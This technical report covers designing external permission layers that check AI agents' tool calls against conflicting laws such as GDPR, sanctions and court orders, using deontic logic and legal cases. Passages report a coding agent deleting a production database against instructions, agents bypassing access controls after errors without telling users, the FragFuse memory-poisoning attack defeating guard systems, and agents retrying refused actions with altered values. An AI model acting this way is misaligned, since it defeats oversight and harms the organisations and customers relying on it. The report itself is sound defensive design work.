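# Combining conflicting regulations into one permission layer for general-purpose AI agents

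## What a permission layer is and why one agent meets many regimes

A permission layer is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can act on. It checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person with the authority to decide (escalation). The agent is a large language model with access to an organisation's other software, so it can send files, pay invoices and change records as well as write text. The permission layer runs outside the model and applies rules the organisation has written.

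Many of those rules have to implement laws. A company that operates in several countries must follow data-protection law, sanctions law, banking law and court orders in each of them. A regime is a body of binding rules from one authority, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or US sanctions law. Legislatures write these regimes separately, and occasionally two of them conflict over the same action. The software still has to return a single decision, because it can't both send a payment and block it.

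### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs, such as looking up an order, sending an email or transferring money. In the process described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model emits a structured message, the tool call, with the tool's name and the input values. The application runs the function and sends back the result, and the model either makes another call or finishes with an answer. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to the page. *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the same division between model and application for the models AWS hosts.

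A permission layer can therefore step in while the action is still only a message. A shared message format, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, makes such a layer easier to build. In the MCP version of 28 July 2026, described on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each call is sent on its own and names the software that sent it. The protocol no longer keeps a session, so the permission layer receives calls one at a time, with no history unless someone adds it.

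### Why the check sits outside the model

An easier way to control an agent is to write the rules into the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), an IBM Research survey of how developers enforce policy on AI applications, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model may not comply. The survey's leading example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

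That agent went wrong without being attacked, and Baracaldo cites an experiment by Jha and colleagues in which others did too. They exposed agents to simulated versions of ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where an agent met such an error, it then did something dangerous, such as getting around an access control, and in over half of those cases it never told the user. Deliberate attacks make matters worse. FragFuse, an attack Baracaldo describes, splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless text in the agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts, as well as three guard systems that rely on language models.

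AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* draws the same conclusion. It advises customers to treat the large language model (LLM) as "an untrusted actor", since text planted in an email or a web page can pass for a command. Separate AWS guidance rates the risk of omitting an external check as high. AWS sells such checks and IBM publishes its own gateway, so neither is neutral, but the deleted database and the broken guard systems are evidence independent of their claims.

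Programmers could also put the checks into each tool's code. AWS concedes that this is more robust than a prompt, but objects that the rules are then spread across dozens of programs, so an auditor can't read them all in one place.

### One call, step by step

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a commercial permission layer of this kind. It became generally available on 3 March 2026 in thirteen AWS regions, including Frankfurt, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, and a policy engine stores and evaluates the rules. Baracaldo uses the older security terms for these two jobs, "enforcement point" for the gateway's and "decision point" for the engine's. Both the gateway and the engine are outside the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The rules are written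 in Cedar, an open-source language for specifying who may do what.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a company with a refund tool. The company's rule permits a refund only if the user's name is John and the amount is below $500.

Suppose John asks the agent to refund $450 on order 12345 because the product was defective. The model generates a call to the refund tool with the order number, amount and reason. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway, along with an access token that identifies John. Before the call reaches the refund system, the gateway sends the engine a request that states who is acting, what they want to do, to what, and in what circumstances. The engine compares the request with every rule that applies. John's rule matches and no prohibition does, so the engine returns "allow". The gateway then runs the tool, and the refund system's reply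 goes back to the agent.

If a colleague of John's makes the same request, no rule matches, so the engine returns "deny" and the refund system never receives the call. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows the error the agent gets, which ends in "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". Refusing any request that no rule expressly permits is called default deny. A gateway with an engine but no rules therefore refuses every tool call. The engine also refuses any request that matches an explicit prohibition, however many permits also match. Letting a prohibition override every permit is only one of several possible combining algorithms, which are fixed procedures for turning several decisions into one.

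Either way, the service logs the decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring system, where compliance staff can look it up. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine still makes decisions and the service logs them, but the gateway doesn't enforce them. This lets the organisation see what its rules would have blocked before it switches them on.

The Model Context Protocol's tool specification treats this type of error message as feedback that a model can use to correct itself and try again with different inputs. This is sensible when the mistake was a badly formatted date, but after a refusal on legal grounds, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal, such as requesting a refund of $499 after being refused one of $600.

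A bigger limitation for enforcing law this way is how little information the engine has. John's name comes from the access token, which the model cannot alter, but the amount and the reason come from the model, which may have got them wrong. Under the schema AWS publishes, an ordinary rule can use the token, the call's own input and very little else. A newer type of rule, which AWS's *Temporal policies* introduces, can also take account of earlier actions in the same session. Neither type can test whether a court has issued an order about this customer, or whether this supplier is on a sanctions list, until somebody looks up those facts and supplies them.

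Some actions never reach the engine. It checks only tools, so the ready-made prompts and readable data resources that an MCP server can also offer always pass. For example, a customer file exposed as a resource would go through unchecked. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, usually finish before the company's software receives any notice of them. An agent's plain written reply to a customer also bypasses the engine because it isn't a tool call, so an organisation that wants its permission layer to govern what the agent tells people has to make sending a message a tool.

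### Why a general-purpose agent meets more regimes

A single-purpose program follows steps that a developer set in advance. If it only issues refunds, a lawyer can review those steps once, list the laws that apply, and have the developer build the requirements into the program. The list may be long (a bank's payment system has to comply with sanctions, money laundering and data protection laws), but it changes only when the program or the law changes.

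Nobody can draw up that list beforehand for a general-purpose agent, because the model chooses the steps while it works. AWS concedes that hard-coding the workflow would remove this uncertainty. But it would also remove the reason for using a language model, leaving a traditional program with a chat interface. So the agent still chooses its own steps, and any regime that some combination of its tools might touch can apply. One email tool can send an invoice, a medical record or a warning to a suspect, and different laws apply to each even though the tool's name is the same.

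One response is to write the rules for each task as it arises. Baracaldo describes Conseca, a system built on the premise that anticipating every context and task of a general-purpose agent may not be feasible. Conseca has a language model draft a policy for the task at hand, which conventional software then strictly enforces. The enforcement is reliable, but the policy can differ from one run to the next. That variation may be tolerable for a user's personal preferences, but a regulator seems unlikely to accept it for a statute.

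### From a regulation to a rule

Baracaldo sorts what developers call "policy" into six groups: regulations, limits on content and behaviour, business rules, traditional security rules, system requirements, and the specifications that shape a model's answers. She then defines policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. This definition excludes regulations such as the GDPR or HIPAA, the US health-privacy statute, because they "require decomposition". People have to break them down into separate rules, each with conditions that software can test, before an engine can run them.

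Some requirements can be written as precise conditions on a tool call, such as "Do not send files of this category to an address outside the EU." An engine like AgentCore's can enforce that rule every time, provided it has the category and the address. Other requirements are vaguer. The GDPR tells companies to use no more personal data than their purpose needs, and no field in a tool call shows whether the data is needed. Baracaldo accepts softer methods, such as a trained classifier, for requirements that are vague by nature, but she objects to using them where a strict check was available.

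Even a precise requirement can change meaning when it is written as a rule. In AWS's refund example, the company wanted a limit of "$500 or less", but the published rule permits only amounts below $500, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500. That error is minor, but the same mistake in a reporting threshold or a retention period would put a company in breach, and the log would show no error because the engine had applied the rule as written.

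Mathematical proof helps with part of this. AWS Greenlight, which AWS put into preview on 1 December 2026, turns a company's guidelines for its agents into formal rules and uses automated reasoning to prove that the agents stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). AgentCore already uses related techniques to catch rules that permit everything or can never apply, although they don't work on rules about session history (InfoQ, 2026). But such a proof starts from the rule as written, so it can't detect whether the person who wrote the rule misread the statute.

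Baracaldo finds that current approaches are "designed to handle only one policy at a time", while real applications have to comply with many overlapping policies. This is a judgement from reading papers and frameworks, and it only partly fits AgentCore, whose engine evaluates all its rules together, but as one undivided set. A Cedar rule's result depends only on the request, so a prohibition has the same effect whether it came from an EU regulation, a Chinese ministry or the company's own refund desk.

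According to Baracaldo, how to handle conflicting policies is still an open question. In her example, one policy bars an agent from sending emails, and another requires it to message an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. Some tools settle such conflicts by text similarity. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for steering conversations, selects the policy whose wording is closest to the user's request, but similar wording has no bearing on which of two laws a company must obey.

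### Four requests

A fictional company illustrates the difficulty. It is the German subsidiary of a US group, sells machine parts, trades in Europe and China, and handles some payments for its customers. It runs one general-purpose agent behind one gateway, with tools to move files, edit customer records, pay invoices and write to customers. Within a week, the agent proposes four actions.

Request A is a transfer of a customer's file from Germany to the United States. A US court hearing a civil lawsuit against the parent company has ordered discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant documents. One of those documents is the file of a customer who lives in Germany, where the subsidiary keeps it. The parent's lawyers ask for the file, and the agent proposes to send it to them. The file contains a lot of personal data, and the GDPR restricts sending such data out of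 the EU. The tool call contains a file number and an address, but nothing about the court.

In Request B, a different customer, also in Germany, asks the subsidiary to delete all the data it has on her, which the GDPR entitles her to ask in many circumstances. The agent proposes the deletion. But the US court has also ordered the group to keep every record that might serve as evidence, including hers. The same call would not have raised this problem the day before the order.

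In Request C, the agent proposes to pay a Chinese supplier's invoice for goods already delivered. US sanctions prohibit dealings with the supplier, and the Chinese authorities have responded with an order that forbids companies to comply with those sanctions. Paying risks breaching the sanctions, and refusing to pay because of them risks breaching the Chinese order.

Request D only requires a reply to a customer who asks why a payment has not arrived. The subsidiary is holding the payment because its staff suspected money laundering and filed a suspicious-activity report, a confidential notice to the authorities, which is still pending. Anti-money-laundering law forbids tipping the customer off, while payment law and data-protection law give customers rights to information about their payments and their data. The agent proposes to reply with the reason for the delay. A reply of "Your payment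 is under review" and one of "We have reported you" would use the same tool and address, and the two calls would differ only in a free-text field.

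## Deciding which regimes apply to an action

Two regimes can conflict over an action only if both apply to it. A permission layer therefore needs an applicability test, which takes a request and a regime and returns whether the regime covers the request. The layer runs this test before checking what the regime permits or prohibits. If the regime doesn't cover the request, its decision is "not applicable", and the layer can ignore that regime for the rest of the evaluation. Treating "not applicable" as a permit would be a mistake. For example, HIPAA doesn't apply to paying an invoice for machine parts, so the layer shouldn't record the payment as permitted by HIPAA.

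Legislators limit their laws by territory, sector, person and time. The test has a part for each, and a request must satisfy all four:

*applies = territory and sector and person and time*

### What real scope clauses test

Article 3 of the GDPR defines two main cases in which the law applies. The first covers any handling of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, wherever the handling takes place. The second covers organisations with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what those people do there. Neither case depends on the person's citizenship or the server's location, so a rule that begins "if the server is in the EU" would miss some data the GDPR covers and include some it doesn't. The first case covers all of the German subsidiary's customer records, including those of its customers in China. The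 GDPR normally wouldn't cover a file that the US parent keeps for its own business on a customer in Brazil.

The territorial scope of the EU AI Act depends on a company's role under Article 2. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) that are in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. The German subsidiary is a deployer. If the parent ran the same agent in Ohio, whether the Act applied would depend on where the agent's output was used. This is hard for a permission layer to check, because a call that sends a report to a colleague in Ohio doesn't contain information about whether the colleague will forward it to Munich.

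HIPAA applies only to the kinds of persons it lists. A "covered entity" is a health plan, a clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data between formats), or a healthcare provider that sends health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. Many of the duties extend to "business associates", the contractors that handle the data for them. Coverage doesn't depend on how sensitive the record is. A blood-test result is protected in the hospital's system, but generally not in a fitness app after the patient types it in. A rule that applied HIPAA to every file labelled "medical" would therefore include the subsidiary's sick notes, which HIPAA doesn't cover. The GDPR does cover them, and gives health data extra protection.

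The person part matters most in Request C, the Chinese supplier's invoice. Most US sanctions programmes bind "US persons": citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A German subsidiary is a separate German company, so most programmes don't bind it directly, although those on Cuba and Iran extend to foreign companies under American ownership or control. But it is also an offence to cause a US person to violate the sanctions, and a dollar payment normally passes through a US bank. If the subsidiary paid in euros through European banks and nobody in the United States took part, there might be no conflict with the Chinese order. The US could still retaliate by sanctioning the subsidiary, but that is a business risk rather than a breach. From here on, we assume the invoice is in dollars. The same test applies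 to the Chinese order, which matters only if it binds this company.

In Request A, the discovery order binds the parent, which is a party to the lawsuit. Under the US federal rules, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", so the order covers the German file only if the parent controls what its subsidiary holds. The tool call will never contain that information, but a lawyer can determine it once for the whole group and record the answer.

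It is often hard to determine when a rule applies. The AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. If a company had encoded the original date in the spring, its rule would have switched on six days after the law changed. The rule also needs the date the system entered service, because the Act largely exempts systems already in use before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly.

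Court orders have start dates too, so the rule for Request B needs the date of the preservation order.

### True and false conflicts

Judges face a version of this problem when a case has links to more than one state. Under interest analysis, a method the American law professor Brainerd Currie developed in the 1950s and 1960s, the judge identifies the policy behind each state's rule and asks whether applying the rule to the facts would serve that policy. If only one state's policy would be served, the case is a "false conflict" and the judge applies that state's law. If both would be served, it is a "true conflict".

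Currie's best-known illustration comes from *Milliken v. Pratt*, an 1878 case. A married woman in Massachusetts guaranteed her husband's debts to a merchant in Maine. Massachusetts law at the time did not let a wife give such a guarantee, but Maine law did. Currie read the Massachusetts rule as meant to protect Massachusetts wives and the Maine rule as meant to protect Maine creditors. On this reading, the outcome depends on where each party lives.

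| Wife lives in | Creditor lives in | Massachusetts rule applies | Maine rule applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Maine | yes | yes | true conflict |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | yes | no | false conflict, Massachusetts law |
| Maine | Maine | no | yes | false conflict, Maine law |
| Maine | Massachusetts | no | no | gap: no rule gives an answer |

As written, the two rules contradict each other in every row. Currie's method changes only their conditions. "A married woman may not guarantee a debt" becomes "a married woman *who lives in Massachusetts* may not guarantee a debt", and the contradiction disappears from three of the four rows. In a permission layer, that extra condition belongs in the rule's applicability test.

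A weakness of this method is that it relies on guessing each law's purpose. Maine may also have wanted to let Maine wives run their own affairs, in which case its rule applies in the last row and there is no gap. Modern regulations such as the GDPR mostly avoid this guesswork because they include a scope clause. Older US statutes often don't, so whoever encodes the rule has to take the scope condition from court decisions.

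In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), American states accused London reinsurers of violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, by conspiring to restrict the kinds of insurance available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found no true conflict, because British law didn't *require* the conduct that American law prohibited, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the Court should first have asked whether Congress meant the Act to reach this conduct in London, and that British interests were relevant to that question even if obeying both laws was possible.

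Currie uses "true conflict" for cases where two interested states have different laws, while the *Hartford* majority reserves it for cases where nobody could comply with both. The majority's meaning is more useful for software that has to choose an action, because if UK law permits an action and US law prohibits it, the software can comply with both by refusing. But a permission layer should follow Scalia's order of steps and decide whether each law applies before comparing them. A later section covers which of two applicable regimes prevails.

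Courts also choose law issue by issue. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a New York driver crashed in Ontario and injured his passenger, who was also from New York. An Ontario statute barred passengers from suing their drivers, mainly to stop the two from colluding against insurers. New York's highest court found that Ontario had no interest in protecting a New York driver and his insurer, and let the passenger sue under New York law. It added that if the dispute had been about how carefully he drove, Ontario's rules of the road would normally have governed. Lawyers call this issue-by-issue approach *dépeçage*. EU law similarly lets the parties to a contract choose different laws for different parts of it.

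A permission layer should attach applicability conditions to each rule rather than to the regime as a whole. In Request A, US procedure governs what the parent has to produce, and the GDPR governs how personal data may leave the EU. The order quantities and technical drawings in the customer's file may contain no personal data. If so, the GDPR's transfer rules would not apply to them, and only the remaining fields would be in dispute. This approach requires maintaining more conditions, and it risks combining rules from several laws in a way no legislature would have passed.

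### How encoding adds conflicts the law doesn't contain

Somebody has to write these conditions in code, and in doing so can create a conflict that the law doesn't contain. Often the cause is a lost exception, meaning a condition under which a regime's own prohibition or duty does not hold. Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, give an example from the Australian Copyright Act. In simplified form, it has two rules:

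- *r31*: if someone doesn't own the copyright in a literary work, they must not copy it.
- *r40*: if someone deals fairly with a literary work for research, they may copy it.

A student who photocopies a few pages meets the conditions of both section 31 and section 40, the research rule. The rules are written in Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language for duties and permissions that other rules can override. When these two rules conflict, the software draws no conclusion until the encoder adds a third statement, *r40 > r31*, which makes the research rule prevail. Lawyers read section 40 as an exception to section 31, but without the third statement the encoded Act seems to contradict itself.

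Coders may leave out some exceptions because they seem too obvious to write down. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may take it for granted that the ban doesn't concern a wheelchair user, but the software has no such assumption built in. The same kind of omission would matter more in Request B. The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It is debatable whether that exception covers a lawsuit in a US court, but if the coder leaves it out, the software will skip that question and report a direct conflict between the GDPR and the preservation order.

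If the people encoding the rules use one word for two legal concepts, the software will treat unrelated rules as overlapping. It can also miss a real conflict if they use two words for one concept, because the rules will appear to concern different things. Cristani and colleagues recommend a shared glossary, since even one person working alone may use different terms for the same idea.

Vague terms are harder still, as *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) shows. In its experiment, fifteen teams had up to five hours to turn a short passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The passage lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans. Student loans have an exception for "undue hardship", which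 American courts interpret by two different standards depending on the region.

The law is clear that each kind of debt on the list needs its own answer, but only two of the fifteen tools, one from each type of team, had that structure right. Some computer scientists read the passage as saying that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan, and built that into their tools. The phrase "undue hardship" is vague, and teams handled it differently. One dropped the hardship exception, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent. Two copied a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers, and six left the user to decide what it meant. The law students all recognised the ambiguity, but five of their six teams read the courts' standards strictly to make them easier to program.

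That last result matters for a permission layer because erring on the side of strictness makes the software prohibit something the law allows. If another regime requires that action, the company has created the conflict itself. Escher and colleagues caution that their teams were students working quickly, in conditions closer to a hackathon than to a bank's compliance department. But a bigger budget may not fix the participants' failure to notice their errors. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

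*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies different encodings of Italy's ambiguous electoral law to data from the 2022 general election and finds that the choice of encoding changes who is elected. It also cites an Australian case in which certified vote-counting software followed a defective reading of an ambiguous statute and changed the result of a council election.

### How far separate encoders agree

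Several people, perhaps in several countries, will encode a multinational's rules, so it matters whether they would encode the same text in the same way. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested this with eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four. After training, both groups encoded three sections of the Australian Copyright Act while the researchers monitored them, and then five more on their own. The researchers counted how many terms and rules the groups had in common, first as written and then after matching terms and rules that were worded differently but meant the same thing.

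They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders each worked alone on nearly the same sections. The coders did one batch without any contact and another after meeting to agree on terms.

| Encoders | Terms shared, as written | Terms shared, wording matched | Rules shared, as written | Rules shared, wording matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, no contact | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
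| Three coders, after agreeing on terms | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Two groups, on their own | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Two groups, monitored | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

Agreeing on terms made the coders' terms much more consistent but had much less effect on their rules. Even after that session, and after the researchers had tidied up the wording, the coders had fewer than 40% of their rules in common. A glossary is worth having, but judging by these figures, it won't make two offices produce the same policy.

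The monitored groups did far better, perhaps because they learned a reliable method or perhaps because they absorbed the same reading of the Act from the people watching them. They also encoded different sections with the monitors than without, so the two halves of the experiment aren't strictly comparable. The percentages are rough because only eleven people took part across both experiments. Two groups can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate.

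Language models can speed up this work. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. They had several models translate part of Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies into formal rules and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. One of the best versions, a GPT-4o fine-tuned on similar examples, produced 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched an expert rule, leaving 16 expert rules without a full match.

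Across all the experiments, the models never confused a duty, a permission and a prohibition, but the GPT-4o version did make errors about when a rule applies. Of its 41 rules whose conclusion matched an expert's, five had the wrong conditions.

The models handled cross-references particularly badly. Under the telecoms code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for "has complied with clause (c)" but didn't reuse it when they encoded clause (c), so no rule could make the condition true.

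The scoring was also harsh in places, because it penalised models for rules that the telecoms code supports but the experts had left out. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and today's much stronger ones would very likely score higher. But a better model can't supply the standard for judging answers that Horner and colleagues see as missing. Only a court can give the authoritative reading of a provision, and courts rule only on the provisions that people bring before them.

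Other tools apply the translated rules directly. Baracaldo describes one that turns policy documents into code attached to an agent's tools, which checks each call before it runs. Another translates health-insurance terms into Prolog, a logic programming language, to decide whether a claim is valid. These tools add speed and, once the rules exist, a check that works the same way every time. Baracaldo says none of them was designed for policies from several stakeholders at once. So they can turn the GDPR and US discovery law into separate sets of rules, but someone still has to work out when each set applies.

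### When the location is unknown

Even when a rule's conditions are correct, a fact needed to apply them may be missing. For example, a rule prohibits sending files like the one in Request A outside the EU, but the agent's call to send the file contains an email address and no country.

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated 16 May, has a definite answer. If a condition refers to a field that doesn't exist, the condition is false, and the engine must not raise an error. Suppose the company writes its prohibition in the draft's terms:

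*if destination_region is not equal to "EU", deny*

Under the draft, every condition on a missing field is false, even a negative one, so a blank doesn't count as "not equal to EU" and the prohibition doesn't apply. If no other rule matches and no external policy engine is connected, the default action applies, which is "allow" unless the company has changed it. With that default, the file goes out, and the log records an allowed action with no matching rule.

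The draft also has a "fail-closed" section, which says the engine must never allow an action if it cannot determine whether the action is permitted. On a plain reading, that should stop the file, but the section's mechanism responds to errors and exceptions, and a missing field may not cause one. The two provisions are inconsistent, though Microsoft may still fix this because the document is a draft.

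A careful company can work around the problem by changing the default to "deny" and writing permits instead of prohibitions, such as "if destination_region equals 'EU', allow". A blank field then leads to a refusal. But the company will also refuse to send files to Munich whenever somebody forgot to fill in the country, and refusing isn't always lawful. Also, each rule in the draft has exactly one condition, consisting of a field, an operator and a value, so the four-part applicability test doesn't fit in a rule. The company would have to work out applicability elsewhere and pass the result in as a separate field, say *gdpr_applies*, which can also be missing.

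Cedar, the language AgentCore uses, has a milder form of the same weakness. If a rule reads a missing field, Cedar raises an error and skips the rule, even if the rule is a prohibition. Cedar then denies the request by default unless another rule permits it. Its validator can catch the mistake in advance if the company has declared the field as optional.

The alternative is to allow a third answer, "undetermined". The logician Stephen Kleene devised rules for calculating with it in the 1930s. False counts as 0, undetermined as ½ and true as 1. Conditions joined by "and" take the lowest value among them, and conditions joined by "or" take the highest. The missing fact often doesn't affect the result, as three cases with the same blank country field show.

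- The German subsidiary writes to a customer whose country is unknown. The first route of Article 3 is true because the subsidiary is established in Germany, so its value is 1. The second route doesn't matter, since "or" takes the highest value. The GDPR applies wherever the customer is.
- The company tests the same message against HIPAA. The subsidiary isn't a covered entity or a business associate, so the person part is 0. "And" takes the lowest value, and HIPAA doesn't apply.
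- The US parent writes to the customer, for business of its own that has nothing to do with Germany. The first route is 0. The second depends on whether the customer is in the EU, so it is ½. The other parts of the test are satisfied, and the result is ½, or undetermined.

Someone has to find the address only in the third case. Under Microsoft's rule, the engine would have treated the GDPR as inapplicable in that case.

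When a result is undetermined because the customer's country is missing, the layer can look it up in the customer database and, if it isn't there, escalate the request to a person. This is only practical if blanks are fairly rare. If half the customer records have no country, staff will soon be approving escalations without reading them. Naming the missing field in the escalation helps, because finding one address is much less work than reviewing a whole request. Once the location is known, the software still has to select the right jurisdiction's rules. The draft Regulation Record, a proposed machine-readable format for regulations, leaves that step unsolved.

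The layer should get the missing country from the customer database or a person, not from the agent, and record which source it used. An agent that receives the error "country required" may guess a country and try again, and a plausible guess such as "Germany" would pass the check.

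## What counts as a conflict between rules

The rules that apply to an action conflict only when nobody can follow them all. Two regimes that cover the same action may agree about it, or differ in a way a company can accommodate. For example, data-protection law and tax law both cover most customer invoices, and companies usually comply with both without much trouble. Identifying a conflict requires exact definitions of what a rule can do to an action, which come from a branch of logic.

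### Permission, prohibition and obligation

Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about what people must, may and must not do. Its standard system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out, takes obligation as basic and defines the other terms from it. If O(p) means "p is obligatory" and ¬ means "not", the definitions are:

- *prohibited*: O(¬p), so not doing p is obligatory
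- *permitted*: ¬O(¬p), so p isn't prohibited
- *optional*: ¬O(p) and ¬O(¬p), so p is neither obligatory nor prohibited

Under these definitions, obligations and prohibitions are two ways of stating the same kind of rule. For example, an order to keep a file is a prohibition on deleting it. A permission is only the absence of a prohibition.

The standard system also assumes that duties never conflict, so if p is obligatory, ¬p is not. This is false of legislation, though reasonable for what a person should do once everything has been weighed. Dropping the assumption isn't enough to fix the system. Suppose one law obliges a company to delete a record and another obliges it not to. The system merges these into one duty, to delete and not delete. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, and in the standard system whatever follows from a duty is also a duty. The company is therefore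 obliged to do everything, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

Some logics prevent the explosion by never merging duties, but this also blocks harmless conclusions. In the encyclopedia's example, a man has made conflicting promises about meeting Jones. He must also visit Tom, and if he visits Tom, he must give him a letter. Without merging, it doesn't follow that he must give Tom the letter, although the letter has nothing to do with Jones. Newer "adaptive" logics suspend merging only for the duties that conflict. A permission layer needs to contain conflicts in the same way, so that a dispute over one customer's record doesn't affect an unrelated invoice.

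The standard system can't represent gaps either, because it classifies every action as obligatory, prohibited or optional. Real legal systems do have gaps. For example, before any law dealt with websites storing people's searches, the practice may have been none of the three.

### Silence and express permission

Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded modern deontic logic, at first accepted that permission is just the absence of a prohibition. In a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), which the Gifford Archives publish as *The Analysis of Norms*, he called this a serious error because new acts keep appearing and no lawmaker can consider them all in advance. He therefore distinguished weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if the lawmaker has also considered it and decided to allow it. This report calls strong permission "express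 permission" because legislation normally grants it in a written provision.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses an example to illustrate the difference between explicitly permitting something and not prohibiting it. The rules in the example let people choose whether to keep a cat and don't mention bobcats. Keeping either animal breaks no rule, but if somebody objects, only the cat owner can cite a rule that allows it.

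An express permission matters most when a prohibition also applies. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an Australian statute that bars people from the credit business unless they hold a licence. The licence is an express permission that works as an exception to the ban. An express permission can also keep a later prohibition from applying. A weak permission can do neither, because no rule states it, and it ends once someone enacts a prohibition.

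The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used the distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971) to criticize the familiar maxim that whatever the law does not prohibit, it permits. If "permits" is meant in the weak sense, it just means "does not prohibit", so the maxim is true by definition and gives a company no information. In the strong sense, the maxim means that the lawmaker has expressly allowed everything it hasn't banned, which is a factual claim and usually false.

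If a regulation doesn't address an action, a default-deny engine blocks it. US sanctions law names people and countries that companies may not deal with, but it mostly doesn't state that companies may pay everyone else. An engine loaded only with those prohibitions would refuse every payment, so somebody at the company writes a permit: "allow the payment if the supplier is not on the list."

The company needs a rule permitting payments that US sanctions law doesn't address, but that rule comes from the company, not the US Treasury. If the person writing it lists the source as "US sanctions law", the log will later show American law permitting a payment that, say, a German court order prohibits. This will look like a disagreement between two governments, even though US law never addressed the question. Rules that permit something only because the law doesn't address it should list the company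 as their source.

Default deny also assumes that doing something needs permission but not doing it does not, a point that von Wright's chapter brings out. He calls a body of rules "closed" if it settles the status of every act, and considers whether a lawmaker could close one by declaring that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Taken literally, this fails because if no rule permits deleting a file and no rule permits keeping it, both are forbidden and nobody can comply. The declaration does work if it forbids only *doing* what no rule permits, since *not* doing it is then permitted.

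Default deny is the weaker version. Its consistency depends on the assumption that refusing to act is always lawful. That holds for most tool calls, but not when a regime imposes a duty to act. A later section covers laws that impose such duties.

### Which pairs of rules conflict

Computer scientists encountered these problems in the 1990s, when large networks began to run on written policies. *Conflict analysis for management policies* (Lupu and Sloman, 1997) distinguishes authorisation policies, which state what a person or program is permitted or forbidden to do to certain objects, from obligation policies, which state what they must or must not do to them. Each kind can be positive or negative, giving four types: A+ (may), A− (may not), O+ (must) and O− (must refrain).

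The pair developed their classification of conflicts further in a 1999 paper, *Conflicts in Policy-Based Distributed Systems Management*. *Modality Conflicts*, a teaching slide from Imperial College London, summarizes the core of the classification. Three pairings can conflict when two policies cover the same actor, action and object: O+ with O−, A+ with A−, and O+ with A−. O− with A+ is not a conflict, because someone who must refrain from an action they are permitted to perform can do so.

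| Pair of rules | Example | Can the company follow both? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit and prohibit (A+/A−) | One law allows a data transfer, another bans it | Yes, by not making the transfer |
| Permit and require to refrain (A+/O−) | The agent has access to payroll files, and its instructions tell it to leave them alone | Yes, by leaving them alone |
| Require and prohibit (O+/A−) | One law requires deleting a record, a court order forbids it | No |
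| Require and require to refrain (O+/O−) | The agent must answer every complaint, and must not write to anyone who is suing the company | No, if someone suing the company complains |
| Two duties that can't both be met | Two authorities each demand the only signed original of a contract by noon | No, because of the facts |

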